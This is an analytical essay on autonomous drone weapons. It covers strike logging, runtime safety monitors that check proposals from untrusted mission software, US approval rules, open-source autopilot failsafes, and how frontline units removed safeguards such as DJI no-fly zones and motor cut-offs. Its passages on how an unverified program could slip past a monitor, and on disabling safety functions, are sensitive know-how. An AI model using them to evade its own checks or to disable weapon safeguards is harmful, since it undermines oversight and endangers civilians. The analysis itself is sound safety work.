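The provenance rules connect a program to its source but don't require a weapon to record which build it flew on a particular mission, so the army still needs a launch registry to connect each drone to its program. The Lieber Institute article warns that rapid updates sent over a network make it harder to keep auditable records current. If the kernel calculated each registry entry from the files actually loaded, the army wouldn't have to rely on a crew to type in the right version.

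### Why armies may resist keeping these records

A captured log could show the enemy where the drone took off, which route it followed and how confident its classifier had to be before it attacked. Encryption protects well against this. PX4's *Log Encryption* describes a scheme in which the autopilot encrypts the log with one key, then encrypts that key with a public key. Only the holder of the matching private key, which can stay at headquarters, can open the log. PX4 does not enable log encryption by default. The wreck may also contain more sensitive material than the log, since the weapon needs its maps and recognition model to work.

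Encryption seriously hinders outside investigators. If Russia had encrypted the computers in Zaporizhzhia, the Ukrainians might have learned little from them beyond the hardware. An army that encrypts its logs can also lose or rewrite them without anyone outside noticing. It can reduce this risk by giving a court or an inspector general one 32-byte hash of each day's records. The hash reveals nothing useful to the enemy, but the recipient can use it later to check whether the army has produced the original records.

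The need for radio silence is a stronger objection to telemetry. Transmissions can reveal a drone's position, and some attacks depend on having no link. SOFX's *Ukraine's AI-Powered Terminator Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* describes a Ukrainian test in which drones flew 3 to 5 km and then began attacking autonomously, with no connection. Piloted drones checked the area afterwards. Investigators attributed the deaths of soldiers and the destruction of a truck to the autonomous drones, although nobody had footage of the strikes. Such an inspection can show what a weapon hit, but not how its software classified the target.

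A registry works under complete radio silence. If commanders can accept one brief signal, the munition could send its 100-byte summary as it begins the final dive. At 9,600 bits a second, this takes less than a tenth of a second. The signal would reveal the munition's position, but only shortly before it explodes. Jamming may still block the signal.

Even a complete log may not explain why a learned classifier chose a label. An entry such as "armoured vehicle, 0.93" records the output but not the reason for it. But investigators can run the saved images through all three archived versions. If A and B label the van correctly and C labels it as an armoured vehicle, the update to C probably caused the error. Investigators can then cover parts of the image, such as a roof rack, and see whether the label changes. These tests show what affected the result, which is often enough information to correct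 the fault or withdraw the version. Investigators need the exact images that the network received, because compression can change a borderline label, and any earlier frames that the software used to track the van.

### Who has to read the record

Records of a strike are of little use unless someone has to examine them, and customary law already requires states to investigate suspected war crimes by their own forces. The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 added that states "must ensure effective internal mechanisms" for investigating and reporting incidents with autonomous weapons that may involve violations, whereas its list of limits uses the weaker "should". The draft also asked states to review modifications that significantly affect how a weapon identifies and selects targets. But it did not require them to keep logs, so a state could set up an investigation office that has almost no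 records to examine.

A practical rule would require an investigator to open the record after any credible report of civilian harm. Some mistakes will never be reported, especially in places outsiders can't reach, so the investigator should also review a random sample of other attacks. By the earlier rule for testing, finding no mistakes in 300 randomly chosen attacks would give 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one attack in 100 was wrong. The sample would have to include attacks whose flight data did not survive, because leaving them out would over-represent munitions that failed to explode. For those attacks, the investigator would use drone footage or inspections where possible.

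The investigator also needs the authority to suspend a version quickly. If the army updates the software every three weeks, it will have replaced the faulty version two or three times before a two-month report is finished, and each new version may have the same fault.

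## Approving a fixed envelope while the software inside it changes

An army that replaces a weapon's mission software every three weeks has no time to repeat a full approval for each version. It could instead approve the envelope once and let developers change the software inside it. If the safety argument depends only on the safety kernel and the equipment that kernel relies on, engineers can replace the mission software without repeating the argument. The argument covers only whether the weapon stays inside its envelope, so each version still needs new tests of how well it chooses targets there.

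In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) work out when the claim holds. Their mathematical analysis covers any machine in which a monitor checks proposals from an unverified program, and they assume the worst about that program. It may have facts that the monitor's sensors miss and access to the monitor's list of permitted actions, and someone may replace it mid-mission. A guarantee that holds against such a program also holds against an ordinary faulty update.

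### What the mission software must not control

The no-bypass condition has two parts in this analysis. The first is the familiar rule that the mission software can reach the controls only through the monitor. Even rare exceptions limit how safe the weapon can be. Suppose careless installation leaves the mission computer wired directly to the warhead in 2 per cent of drones, and a bad update commands a forbidden attack in half of all missions. At least 1 per cent of missions will then break a limit, however good the monitor is.

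The other part concerns information. Unverified claims from the mission software must not expand the set of actions that the monitor permits. Wan and colleagues give the example of a rule that waives the check when the software reports high confidence. A faulty program can report high confidence every time and so avoid the check entirely. Claims that only remove actions from the permitted set do no harm.

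The proof excludes claims such as a "tank" label from the mission software, so a target whitelist cannot safely rely on that label to justify an attack. The kernel can safely use the label only to rule out attacks that it would otherwise allow. Approval of the envelope can therefore carry over to a new software version for limits on place, time and number of attacks. Approval of limits on target class carries over only to the extent that the kernel enforces them with its own measurements, such as the object's length.

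The proof also assumes a single monitor between the program and the controls. A weapon with one monitor for steering and another for the warhead would need further analysis of how their decisions affect each other.

### Why the whole set of permitted actions must be safe

A monitor could test each proposal separately and wrongly permit an unsafe one 5 per cent of the time. That may sound tolerable, but the mission software can try again after a rejection. If all the proposals are unsafe and the monitor's errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through in *k* tries is:

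> 1 − (1 − 0.05)*ᵏ*

The risk is 40 per cent after 10 tries and 92 per cent after 50. It grows even if the software is not hostile, because modern planning programs commonly generate many options and use the first one that passes. How fast it grows depends on how the monitor's errors are correlated. If the monitor makes the same mistake about every proposal, trying again adds no risk. In the worst case, where no two errors coincide, the risk rises by 5 percentage points with each try and reaches 100 per cent after 20.

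For a weapon, the check might be a minimum length, applied to a fresh measurement each time the software proposes an attack on the same car. If an update makes the software propose attacks ten times as often, the chance of a wrong attack could rise greatly even though the kernel has not changed. The 5 per cent figure would then no longer be a sound basis for approval.

The remedy is to limit the probability that the set of actions the monitor would permit contains even one unsafe action. The monitor works out this complete set before it considers any proposal. A safe action keeps the weapon within its limits and leaves the fallback able to take over. Wan and colleagues call the limit on this probability setwise soundness. They prove that it is necessary and sufficient for a limit on unsafe proposals that holds for every possible program.

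A well-designed geofence already works this way. The kernel permits only commands that would be safe from every point in the circle of uncertainty described earlier. If the circle contains the true position, every permitted command is safe, so 50 tries are no riskier than one. If it does not, the kernel may permit a command that takes the weapon over the boundary, but the probability that the circle misses the true position does not increase with the number of commands the mission software tries.

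### Adding up the risk over a flight

Even a small risk at each check adds up over a flight. For a flight with *n* checks, the bound is:

> probability of breaking a limit ≤ *q*₁ + *q*₂ + … + *qₙ* + *η*

Here *q*₁ is the greatest chance that the permitted set at the first check contains an unsafe action, and so on for the later checks. The last term, *η*, is the design risk, meaning the chance that the engineering argument made in advance is wrong, for instance because the fallback performs worse than its designers calculated. The formula has no term for the mission software, so a new version doesn't change the bound.

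A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 12,000 checks in a 20-minute flight. If each check carries a risk of 1 in 100,000, the risks add up to 12 per cent, and the bound is that sum plus the design risk.

| Risk at each check | Bound for one flight, before design risk | Average breaches in 1,000 flights, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 12% | 120 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1.2% | 12 |
| 1 in 12 million | 0.1% | 1 |

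The true risk may be much lower than the bound. A position error that lasts ten seconds affects a hundred checks in a row, and the sum counts it a hundred times. But an authority that knows only the risk at each check can't guarantee that the true risk is lower than the sum.

Engineers can avoid adding up the risk from each check by calculating one probability for the whole flight. If they show that the circle contains the true position throughout the flight with a probability of 99.9 per cent, and the check itself is a fixed calculation with no element of chance, the total risk is at most 0.1 per cent plus the design risk, however many checks the flight involves. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend confining all the statistics to the estimate of the weapon's state.

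The 99.9 per cent figure must apply to all the tracked quantities together. If a kernel tracks 13 independent quantities, such as position, speed and heading, and each estimated range contains the true value 95 per cent of the time, all 13 ranges do so at once only about half the time. The figure must also hold for any mission software the weapon might carry. An error limit measured on flights with the old version may fail with a new one that routes the weapon over water more often, because camera navigation works poorly there. Engineers would have to derive the limit from the worst conditions the envelope allows, or have the kernel forbid such routes.

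Confirming a breach rate below 0.1 per cent by flight tests alone would take about 3,000 flights without a breach, by the testing rule given earlier. Those flights would need software written to break the limits, since a program that stays within them hardly tests the monitor. These tests are expensive, but the army has to pay for them once per kernel instead of 17 times a year.

### Situations that a monitor cannot tell apart

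No monitor can separate two situations that produce the same sensor data. Suppose a kernel must permit attacks on lorries carrying ammunition and forbid attacks on lorries carrying furniture, and its sensors register only a large warm vehicle. Let *a* be the chance that it permits an attack on the furniture lorry and *b* the chance that it refuses one on the ammunition lorry. Wan and colleagues prove that:

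> *a* + *b* + *δ* ≥ 1

*δ* measures how far the sensor data from the two kinds of lorry differ. It is 0 if the readings follow identical patterns and 1 if they never overlap. If *δ* is 0, a kernel that permits 90 per cent of the attacks on ammunition lorries will permit at least 90 per cent of those on furniture lorries. If *δ* is 0.5, it will still permit at least 40 per cent.

A better checking rule can't overcome this limit, and observing for longer doesn't help when the readings follow identical patterns in both situations. A different sensor may help by raising *δ*. Without one, the options are to rule out the dangerous situation before launch, by sending the weapon only where the commander has good reason to believe there are no civilian lorries; to permit only actions that are safe in both situations, such as circling and watching without attacking; or to use the fallback, which here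 means ending the mission.

The same limit applies to spoofed satellite signals that are indistinguishable from genuine ones, so a kernel that relies on satellite signals alone can't be both safe and useful.

### Fast software changes on the X-62A

The X-62A, a modified F-16, is the clearest public example of rapid software change inside a fixed envelope. According to The Air Current, an aviation news service, the aircraft has a system of "safety trips" that monitors more than 200 limits and was proven in the late 1990s. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disconnects the experimental software, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. In 2022 the Air Force installed new computers for machine learning but did not change the safety trips.

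That December, AI programs from two research projects flew the aircraft on 12 test flights in 16 days. The Air Force Research Laboratory reports that engineers could switch from one project's program to the other's in minutes. One team could also update its program with data from a flight and fly the new version within hours. An official on that team credited the design of the safety trips for allowing this without airworthiness or safety problems.

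Dogfights against a crewed F-16 followed in 2023, with the aircraft coming within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Over 21 test flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*). Repeating a conventional approval for each new version of the software would have been impractical.

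However, a safety pilot was aboard with an independent means of disconnecting the AI. The pilots never had to use it during the dogfights, but even 21 flights without an intervention would show with 95 per cent confidence only that a pilot would need to step in on fewer than about one flight in seven. The published accounts also do not report how often the automatic trips took over, and each time they did, they relied on a person as the fallback.

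The envelope was also designed to keep the aircraft from damaging itself or flying out of control. The school's chief test pilot told The Air Current that the trips "protect the airplane very, very well". The safety of people on the ground depended on the safety pilot and on the choice of where to fly. An autonomous weapon could stay within all 200 limits while attacking the wrong target, such as a school bus.

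Test planning reduced the risk further. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) examines a proposed flight test in which a neural network would fly in formation with another aircraft. The safety trips would act as a second monitor behind a purpose-built one. The plan called for engineers to script or plan every scenario and simulate it beforehand, and for a human pilot to fly the aircraft into and out of the test range. The analysis covers only part of what an operational system would need, because an army can't script its enemy's movements.

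### Later tests on the X-62A and other F-16s

In April 2026 the X-62A made 27 autonomous interceptions over eight flights. An AI program used live infrared sensor data to steer towards a T-38 jet, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed with live sensors*. In a parallel programme, engineers installed a third party's AI program and tested new rules to keep it within limits set by the user. This parallel programme is closer to what a weapon needs, because a commander has to set new limits for each mission. Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that the teams finished all ground testing for both programmes within three months.

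This is quick for new sensors, computing hardware and software from another company, but far slower than the hours needed to revise an AI program in 2022. The difference suggests that changes around the envelope will continue to take longer than changes inside it. People were still on board in 2026. A photograph caption in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) names two people leaving for one of the interception missions.

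In July, DARPA (2026) announced flights of ordinary F-16s fitted with a kit that lets an AI program fly them. Engineers added the kit without changing the aircraft's core software. A pilot stays in the cockpit and can switch between human and AI control. The flights show that an air force can add replaceable AI software to an existing aircraft, although the fallback is again a human pilot.

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports a more demanding test of a monitor, using a filter based on control barrier functions on the X-62A. The filter smoothly mixes the pilot's commands with those of a backup manoeuvre, giving the manoeuvre more weight as the aircraft approaches a limit. In 14 test scenarios over five flights, it enforced acceleration limits, altitude limits and a geofence, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them.

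Such attempts test the claim about replaceable software better than flights with a well-behaved AI do, because the proof has to cover hostile commands. However, fourteen scenarios is a small sample. The filter also needs a mathematical model of how the aircraft responds, so its guarantee applies only to the aircraft that was modeled.

### What American rules require after a change

The Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons keeps mission software within the safety argument. After a weapon has passed its initial operational tests, every change must go through suitable verification and testing to ensure that critical safety features have not degraded. Testers should use automated tools whenever feasible and must identify any new operating states.

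An operating state is what the system is doing, such as searching or returning to a disposal point. If an update adds a state in which the munition lands and waits, the department's chief operational tester can order tests of that state. An update that changes how the weapon moves between states may require a new operational test of the whole system.

A well-isolated kernel would shorten part of the testing. Testers could confirm that its hash is unchanged, run a standard set of attempts to break each limit, and check whether the new mission software delays the monitor. They would still have to test what the new software attacks inside the envelope.

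Some changes also require a new senior review. The directive lists five things that may differ from the approved version:

- the system's algorithms;
- the intended missions;
- the intended operating environments;
- the intended sets of targets;
- the countermeasures expected from an adversary.

A new version of a weapon needs a review if it changes enough to fall outside the scope of the earlier approval. Three senior officials must then approve it before formal development and again before fielding. If a weapon got a new version every three weeks and each one met this test, it would need about 34 rounds of senior approval a year.

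The directive does not define "substantially", so much depends on how officials describe the scope of the first approval. If they approve one particular recognition model, any retraining might fall outside the approval. They could instead approve any model that passes a fixed test, for listed types of vehicle and within locked limits. The wording appears to allow this, and it would be the closest current American policy comes to approving an envelope. Countermeasures would still be a problem, because a new enemy decoy or jammer is often the reason for a wartime update and is also one of the five grounds for a new review.

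Some weapons don't need the senior review, including operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed ships or staffed bases from sudden attacks and engage only equipment, such as incoming missiles. For other weapons, the deputy secretary can waive the senior review for urgent military need, but the waiver doesn't cover the separate section on retesting, so even an urgent update must go through the safety tests. The directive also requires a legal review of modifications.

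### The speed that the 2026 software instruction seeks

The Department of War instruction of September 2026, described earlier for its provenance rules, encourages faster change by telling developers to treat software as "never done" and to release working versions frequently. It also calls for testing, security scans and compliance checks to be "continuous activities, not final gates". It sets no interval between versions, so a three-week cycle would be neither required nor too slow.

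The instruction delegates decisions to the lowest practical level and calls for officials to accept automated evidence, whereas the directive requires three of the department's most senior officials to approve a substantially changed weapon before it can proceed. The instruction doesn't list the directive among its references or explain how a weapons programme should satisfy both.

A separate kernel could partly reconcile them. The instruction favours modular designs in which developers can release each component independently, so they could keep revising the mission software while the kernel stayed fixed. But the instruction also applies its principle that software is never finished to firmware, and it makes no exception for a component whose value comes from not changing. A programme manager who wants a fixed kernel may have to argue for it, and should write the reasons into the first approval.

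The instruction is stricter about code written by AI. Developers must treat it as unverified and review it before use, and a human must approve any AI-generated change to security- or safety-critical functions. A weapon's target classifier should count as safety-critical even though it sits outside the kernel, because it determines what the weapon hits inside the envelope.

### Changes that void the approval

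Wan and colleagues allow the program behind the monitor to change freely only if the method of estimating the weapon's state, the check, and the fallback all stay the same. Some changes that look routine alter one of these or an assumption behind it.

**A faster airframe** affects all three. In the earlier example, raising a drone's speed from 40 to 60 metres per second more than doubled the distance it needed to turn away from a boundary. The fallback also becomes more dangerous. A disarmed 10 kg munition hits the ground with about 18,000 joules at 60 m/s, compared with 8,000 at 40, so a crash site that was acceptable before may not be now. A new motor, a different propeller or a change to one speed setting can make the drone faster. If the kernel caps the speed at the approved value, the old analysis of turning distance still holds after any of these changes.

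A new warhead changes how far from the target people may be hurt. Suppose the kernel blocks attacks within 50 m of the boundary because the old warhead's fragments reach that far. If the new warhead's fragments reach 150 m, a permitted attack could injure people 100 m outside the boundary. Widening the margin to 150 m would reduce the share of a one-kilometre square in which the weapon may attack from 81 to 49 per cent.

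Extra weight can also increase the turning distance, from 183 m to about 300 m if it limits the 40 m/s drone to 30 degrees of bank instead of 45. The kernel's block on detonation may also stop working, since a warhead with a mechanical impact fuze can explode without an electrical command. Designers could fit each approved warhead with an electronic identifier and have the kernel release the munition for launch only if it detects one.

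**New fence data** need not void the approval, since commanders often have to move fences. The authority can approve conditions that every fence must meet, such as a minimum width. The 40 m/s drone flies a circle about 326 m across, so it could not circle inside a corridor 300 m wide, even if the polygon is valid. The fence must also leave room for the expected position error and contain a disposal point the drone can reach. Planning software can check all this before launch, but it is less able to judge a move from farmland to a city. The kernel would enforce the new boundary just as accurately, but a fallback that crashes the munition in an empty field may have no safe equivalent in a city. The directive also treats a different operating environment as a possible reason for a new review.

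**A new target class** may take only one line in the whitelist, but it can undo the checks that support the list. The minimum length of 5.5 m in the earlier example passed tanks and rejected ordinary cars. If a commander wants to add armed pickup trucks 5.3 m long, engineers have to lower the minimum to about 4.2 m to allow for the same 20 per cent measurement error. Most readings of a 4.5 m car would then pass as well. Engineers would also have to add many images of armed pickups and of the far more numerous civilian ones to the frozen test set before they could estimate how often the weapon would confuse the two.

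## Safety functions in open-source autopilots and their modification by frontline units

Approving an envelope does little good if the crew that launches the weapon has removed its limits. In the Russia-Ukraine war, units routinely change their drones' software and wiring, often with help from volunteer programmers. Much of the software is open source, so anyone can read and rewrite it. Most of these drones are remotely piloted, but developers are adding autonomous functions to the same kinds of flight controller. Crews' reasons for removing safeguards from piloted drones are likely to apply to autonomous ones too.

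### Where the software has turned up

ArduPilot handled navigation for the drones in Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian attack on Russian airfields, according to Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025). Chris Anderson, one of ArduPilot's creators, said he had started the project in his basement 18 years earlier (404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software*). Scroll.media's *Spider’s Web* mentions a captured Ukrainian heavy bomber drone, known as a Baba Yaga, that reportedly carried ArduPilot.

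Betaflight is more common on small first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers through a live camera feed. *How software modifications affects drone warfare*, a Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences paper by a master sergeant in the Swedish Armed Forces, reports that the "overwhelming majority" of drones on both sides use open-source software such as Betaflight and ELRS, which runs the radio link.

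In March 2026 a Russian drone technician told the state news agency TASS that all Russian FPV drones now run domestic firmware (*All Russian FPV drones run on domestic firmware*). This may be a smaller change than it sounds, because some of the best-documented Russian firmware is modified Betaflight and ELRS. About a week later, Russian developers and a military unit announced a new tool for configuring drones that run modified Betaflight in the field, according to www1.ru's *Domestic software for FPV drones created by Russian military* (2026).

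Few public reports link PX4 to particular combat drones in this war. Its safety functions are still worth examining because its manuals describe them in detail and they closely resemble ArduPilot's.

### What the safety functions were designed for

PX4's *Safety* says these functions are meant to protect nearby people and property, and the vehicle if possible. ArduPilot's *Failsafe* says its functions are meant to ease recovery and keep a vehicle from wandering after its pilot loses control. A failsafe is an automatic response to a fault, much like the fallback in a safety kernel. However, neither project designed its failsafes for a vehicle carrying explosives.

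| Function | Civilian purpose | Possible problem in an armed drone |
|---|---|---|
| Arming checks | Stop take-off with a faulty sensor or weak battery | Jamming may keep the drone on the ground |
| Geofence | Keeps the drone inside a permitted area | The usual response may bring a live warhead back |
| Return on lost link | Recovers the drone | It may lead the enemy to the crew |
| Low-battery action | Lands the drone while it still has power | It may land a live warhead beside a house |
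| Motor cut-off | Stops propellers from injuring people and drones from flying away | An enemy who imitates the command can bring the drone down |

In ArduPilot and PX4, arming means enabling the motors. ArduPilot's *MultiCopter Safety* describes a stick movement that the pilot must hold for several seconds before take-off, so that the propellers don't start while someone is handling the drone. PX4 can disarm automatically after landing, which makes it less likely that someone will walk up to spinning propellers. Neither precaution prevents a separately wired warhead from exploding.

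The geofences are also looser than a weapon needs. According to PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, the ordinary fence responds only after the drone has crossed it. The fixed-wing drone in the earlier example, flying straight at the boundary at 40 m/s, would therefore be about 183 m outside by the time it had turned parallel to the fence. PX4's development version adds an inner boundary that triggers first, but it is off unless the user sets a margin. The recommended margin for a fixed-wing drone is at least the radius of its holding circle, with more for tailwind and position error. For a multirotor, it is at least the stopping distance, *v*²/(2*a*), where *v* is the top speed and *a* is the braking acceleration, which gives 40 m at 20 m/s and 5 m/s².

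When the radio link fails, Betaflight by default waits about 1.5 seconds and then stops the motors, so the drone falls, as Oscar Liang's *What's Failsafe and How to Setup on FPV Drone* explains. *Emergency & FailSafe*, a guide from the drone maker GEPRC, calls this the safest option for a drone without satellite navigation. Such a drone cannot find its way home, and if its motors kept running it might fly into people or property.

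### Why returning home can be dangerous

A photographer whose drone loses its radio link usually wants it back. ArduPilot's *Battery Failsafe* likewise recommends returning the drone to its launch point when the battery runs low, and warns that cutting the motors in flight is dangerous and that most users should avoid it.

A crew may be standing at the launch point when an armed drone returns. If the warhead is live and the fuze responds to contact, a rough landing could kill them. An enemy observer can also follow the drone back and direct artillery at the landing site. In both cases, crashing in an empty field would be safer than returning. No public report appears to document an armed drone killing its crew this way, so the danger is inferred from how the return function works.

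A drone returning home on a spoofed position may try to land in a village 2 km from its launch point. If ArduPilot has no good position estimate, it lands the drone where it is, which may be no safer.

PX4 ranks its responses by severity, from a warning up to flight termination, and takes the more severe one if two faults occur together. In one example from the manual, a drone is set to return if it loses one link and to land if it loses another, so it lands if it loses both. This ranking makes sense for an unarmed drone, but it could cause an armed one to land a live munition in a street instead of carrying it back across open country. As with the earlier conflict between a geofence and the ground, the right order depends on the mission.

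Users can also set ArduPilot's *Radio Failsafe* to let a drone continue a programmed mission after it loses the link, which suits a survey drone mapping fields beyond radio range. An armed drone with this setting keeps flying after the crew has lost the ability to stop it. If separate software chooses the targets, the setting removes the last point at which a person could intervene.

### Settings that anyone can change

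Users can edit the parameters that control all these functions, so none of them is a hard-coded limit. Several are off by default, including PX4's maximum flight time and its flight termination, which is disabled because shutting a vehicle down in the air is dangerous. Users can also turn off ArduPilot's lost-link and low-battery responses. *Flight Safety*, a guide for the common ground-control program QGroundControl, warns that disabling the arming checks can be dangerous but leaves the choice to the user.

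This flexibility is reasonable for civilian users, whose vehicles range from toy helicopters to survey aircraft, but it also makes mistakes easy. If a workshop copies the settings of a drone with a disabled geofence to a batch of fifty, the geofence will be disabled on all of them, and every drone will still report the official autopilot version.

Locking the settings menu would not prevent the removal of a safety function, because the source code is public and a programmer can build a version without it. To make the function a hard-coded limit, a manufacturer would need signed firmware and authenticated settings, or a separate kernel that the autopilot cannot change.

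### What the licences and developers permit

ArduPilot uses version 3 of the GNU General Public License (GPLv3), which has no exception for weapons. ArduPilot's *License (GPLv3)* confirms that anyone may use the code without the team's authorization or involvement. Companies that sell products containing ArduPilot must tell customers that it is open source and make the source code available to them. Betaflight also uses the GPL. PX4 uses the more permissive BSD license, which lets companies keep their changes private.

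The developers' own rules are stricter. ArduPilot's code of conduct (2018) describes the project's aim as vehicles "for the peaceful benefit of all". It forbids development team members from knowingly supporting weaponization, changing the code for that purpose, or designing, testing or using armed systems that run the code. The rule applies even when they are not representing the project. ArduPilot's newer guidelines for AI coding assistants prohibit them from generating code that supports weaponization.

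These rules bind contributors but not the armies that download the software. In the forum thread *To what extent is this ecosystem used in military cases*, a developer called military use regrettable and pointed to the team's vote against involvement, but the team can do little else. Some hardware makers also object. Holybro's *Code of Conduct* prohibits selling its products for integration into weapons, but a buyer can conceal the intended use or go through a reseller.

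The developers' refusal also reduces safety, because armies and volunteers have to design a fallback for a drone with a warhead without help from the people who understand the autopilot best.

### Removing the limits from DJI drones

Unlike the open-source projects, the Chinese manufacturer DJI built some limits into firmware that users were not supposed to change. Hunterbrook's *China’s DJI, World’s Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports* describes the no-fly zones DJI maintained around places such as airports, prisons and nuclear plants. A drone inside a zone could not take off, and one that reached the edge would slow down and hover.

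In July 2023 a volunteer group called Russian Hackers for the Front set out to remove such limits. Shakirov's *Hackers Disrupt Russia's Drone Weaponization Network* reports that within weeks the group released the "1001" firmware for the DJI Mavic 3, a small quadcopter that both armies use. The firmware removes the no-fly zones and the limits on height and distance, stops the drone from broadcasting its identity, and permits flight without satellite navigation. Once it is installed, nobody can restore the original software. The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones* adds that the firmware also lets the drone use high-capacity batteries.

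The group claimed to have converted 100,000 drones by August 2024, 200,000 by March 2025 and 250,000 by the end of May. Outsiders can't verify these figures, and one specialist on Russian drones has questioned them. Shakirov finds them plausible, since they imply only one or two drones a day at each of more than 400 service centres. Even if the true total were a tenth of the claimed one, DJI's restrictions would have failed on a large scale.

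Ukrainians had an even more urgent reason to change DJI's software. The standard firmware broadcast the operator's position, a civilian safety feature intended to let the authorities find whoever was flying a drone. Russian forces with the right receiver could aim artillery at that position. C4ISRNET reports that Ukrainians developed a workaround to hide it, and that DJI tried to block the workaround.

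On 13 January 2025, DJI replaced the mandatory no-fly zones in its apps in the United States with warnings that the pilot can override, according to Mezha's *Drone maker DJI shuts down its system for restricting flights* (2025). Even a limit that users cannot remove may therefore disappear when the manufacturer changes its policy.

The "1001" network depended on central control. The group never published the firmware and installed it only through laptops at the service centres, apparently to keep it from civilians and Ukrainians. In July 2025 attackers broke into the group's servers, displayed false messages on the laptops and shut the system down. The group checked recent installations and reported finding no changes to the firmware. If the attackers had altered it, they might have planted the same fault in hundreds of drones a day. An army that sends out every approved update from one server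 would face a similar risk, which it could reduce by signing the updates with a key stored elsewhere.

### Longer failsafes and the loss of the motor cut-off

The Russian changes to ELRS are the clearest documented case of crews losing a safety function and getting hurt as a result. Ukrainian electronic warfare operators had learned to imitate the pilot's control signal and could stop a drone's motors in flight or flip it so that it crashed. In 2024 a Russian group began developing a version of ELRS called TLRS to counter this.

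According to the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences article, the developers lengthened the delay before the lost-link failsafe acts and removed the ability to stop the motors in the air. Even the legitimate pilot then couldn't stop them once the drone was armed, which led to some injuries. The article does not give their number or severity.

A longer delay before the motors stop can let a drone cross a jammed area. If jamming blocks the link along a 100 m stretch, a drone flying at 25 m/s needs four seconds to cross it. A delay of 1.5 seconds stops the motors partway across, while a delay of more than four seconds lets the drone reach the other side, where the pilot regains control. But if the link never returns, the drone keeps flying with nobody in control until the delay ends. Each extra ten seconds of delay takes it another 250 m, possibly towards people who would have been safe if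 it had dropped.

The same group maintains a modified version of Betaflight called TBF. Version 7.7, released on 16 December 2025, reportedly warns the pilot when the drone receives a command to stop its motors, because the command suggests that a capable jamming team is nearby. Developers have also added functions that are closer to hard-coded limits, including a "suicide" function for lost drones. Field modification can therefore add safeguards as well as remove them, although these serve the unit rather than civilians.

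Updates arrived monthly or every two weeks, and the developers seem to have known which version worked best in which area. The author counted at least 25 Russian builds, about four of which received regular updates during 2025. A test authority would struggle to examine them all, and investigators would need the hash of a drone's exact build to know whether it still had a working cut-off.

### Warheads and firing circuits fitted near the front

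FPV drones often arrive without a warhead. Texty's *From repair to innovation* describes a Ukrainian workshop near the front where technicians test new drones, change their radio frequencies and internal settings, and solder on the boards that fire the warhead. Preparing each drone takes 15 to 30 minutes.

One Ukrainian serviceman estimates that about 90 per cent of the army's drone munitions are improvised (Kryzhanivska, 2026, *Drone warfare in Ukraine*). He considers factory munitions better because engineers have designed and tested them properly, but he says there are too few of them, which explains why units build their own. The available ones also sometimes don't fit. One brigade received small drones and, separately, 8.5 kg bombs that it couldn't use.

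The technician who connects the firing board decides whether the warhead can be fired without going through the safety kernel, and this is a more serious problem for the kernel than altered flight software.

The Ukrainian manufacturer Vyriy has started fitting a factory-made firing board to all its drones. According to the company's description, reported in dev.ua's *Miltech manufacturer Vyriy offered to "taste" its Popcorn*, the board has four stages of protection against accidental activation, a mechanical device that breaks the detonator circuit during transport, and a display that shows the pilot the board's status. An activation delay of up to two minutes further protects the crew. The company also added detonation by remote command at the request of military teams.

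The board is a promising place for hard-coded limits because it sits directly between the electronics and the explosive. So far, its published safeguards mainly protect the crew. The board also supports drones that lie in wait and self-destruct after 48 hours. That is much shorter than the 30 days Amended Protocol II allows for scattered anti-personnel mines, but still long enough for civilians to return to a road. The company gives no failure rate for the self-destruct mechanism.

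There is little evidence on accidents caused by field modifications. On 27 May 2026 the munition on an interceptor drone exploded in western Ukraine, killing two soldiers and injuring a third (Euromaidan Press' *Two Ukrainian soldiers died during Russian drone attack*). Investigators seized the remote controls and opened a criminal case, but had not established the cause. The explosion shows how dangerous the work is, but it should not be attributed to field modification. There appear to be no public figures for how many crew members or civilians field modifications have harmed, and armies have little reason to publish any.

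### The case against locking the software

Manufacturers could respond with anti-tamper measures, such as firmware that accepts only signed replacements or a sealed circuit that erases its keys when someone opens it. Weapons makers have traditionally used such measures to keep an enemy from copying captured technology, but here they would also serve to stop the weapon's own crew from modifying it.

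Crews have strong reasons to object to locked software. In the Texty account, a technician fixed a video fault in an hour, whereas sending the drones to the manufacturer would have taken two days each way. Pilots also realised that Russian forces were locating their launch positions from the drones' strong video signal at take-off. The workshop changed the program so that pilots could take off at low power and raise it later, then installed the new version on every drone. If the manufacturer had locked that software, the crews would have kept revealing their position while they waited for an update.

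Conditions also vary along the front. For *Ukraine's Drone Ecosystem and the Defence of Europe*, Matlack, Schwartz and Gill (2025) interviewed twelve soldiers, officials and volunteers in Ukraine in 2024. One reconnaissance pilot distinguished "easy" sectors, where outdated drones still worked, from "hard" ones with much stronger opposition. According to the study, it often takes weeks to go from a new problem to a solution and then to the enemy's response, a speed partly due to direct contact between units and small teams of engineers. A single approved configuration for a front of about 1,000 km would suit many sectors badly.

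One soldier told Matlack and colleagues that his unit needed hundreds of FPV drones a week. Inspecting 200 drones would take about 17 hours, even at five minutes each.

These are good arguments for leaving radios, video, flight tuning and most navigation open, but they are weaker for a stay-out zone around a hospital or the rule that keeps a warhead unarmed until it is well away from the crew. A unit seldom needs to change how these checks work, although it must be able to enter new coordinates. Locking only these checks would still let the workshop make nearly all the changes that the published accounts describe.

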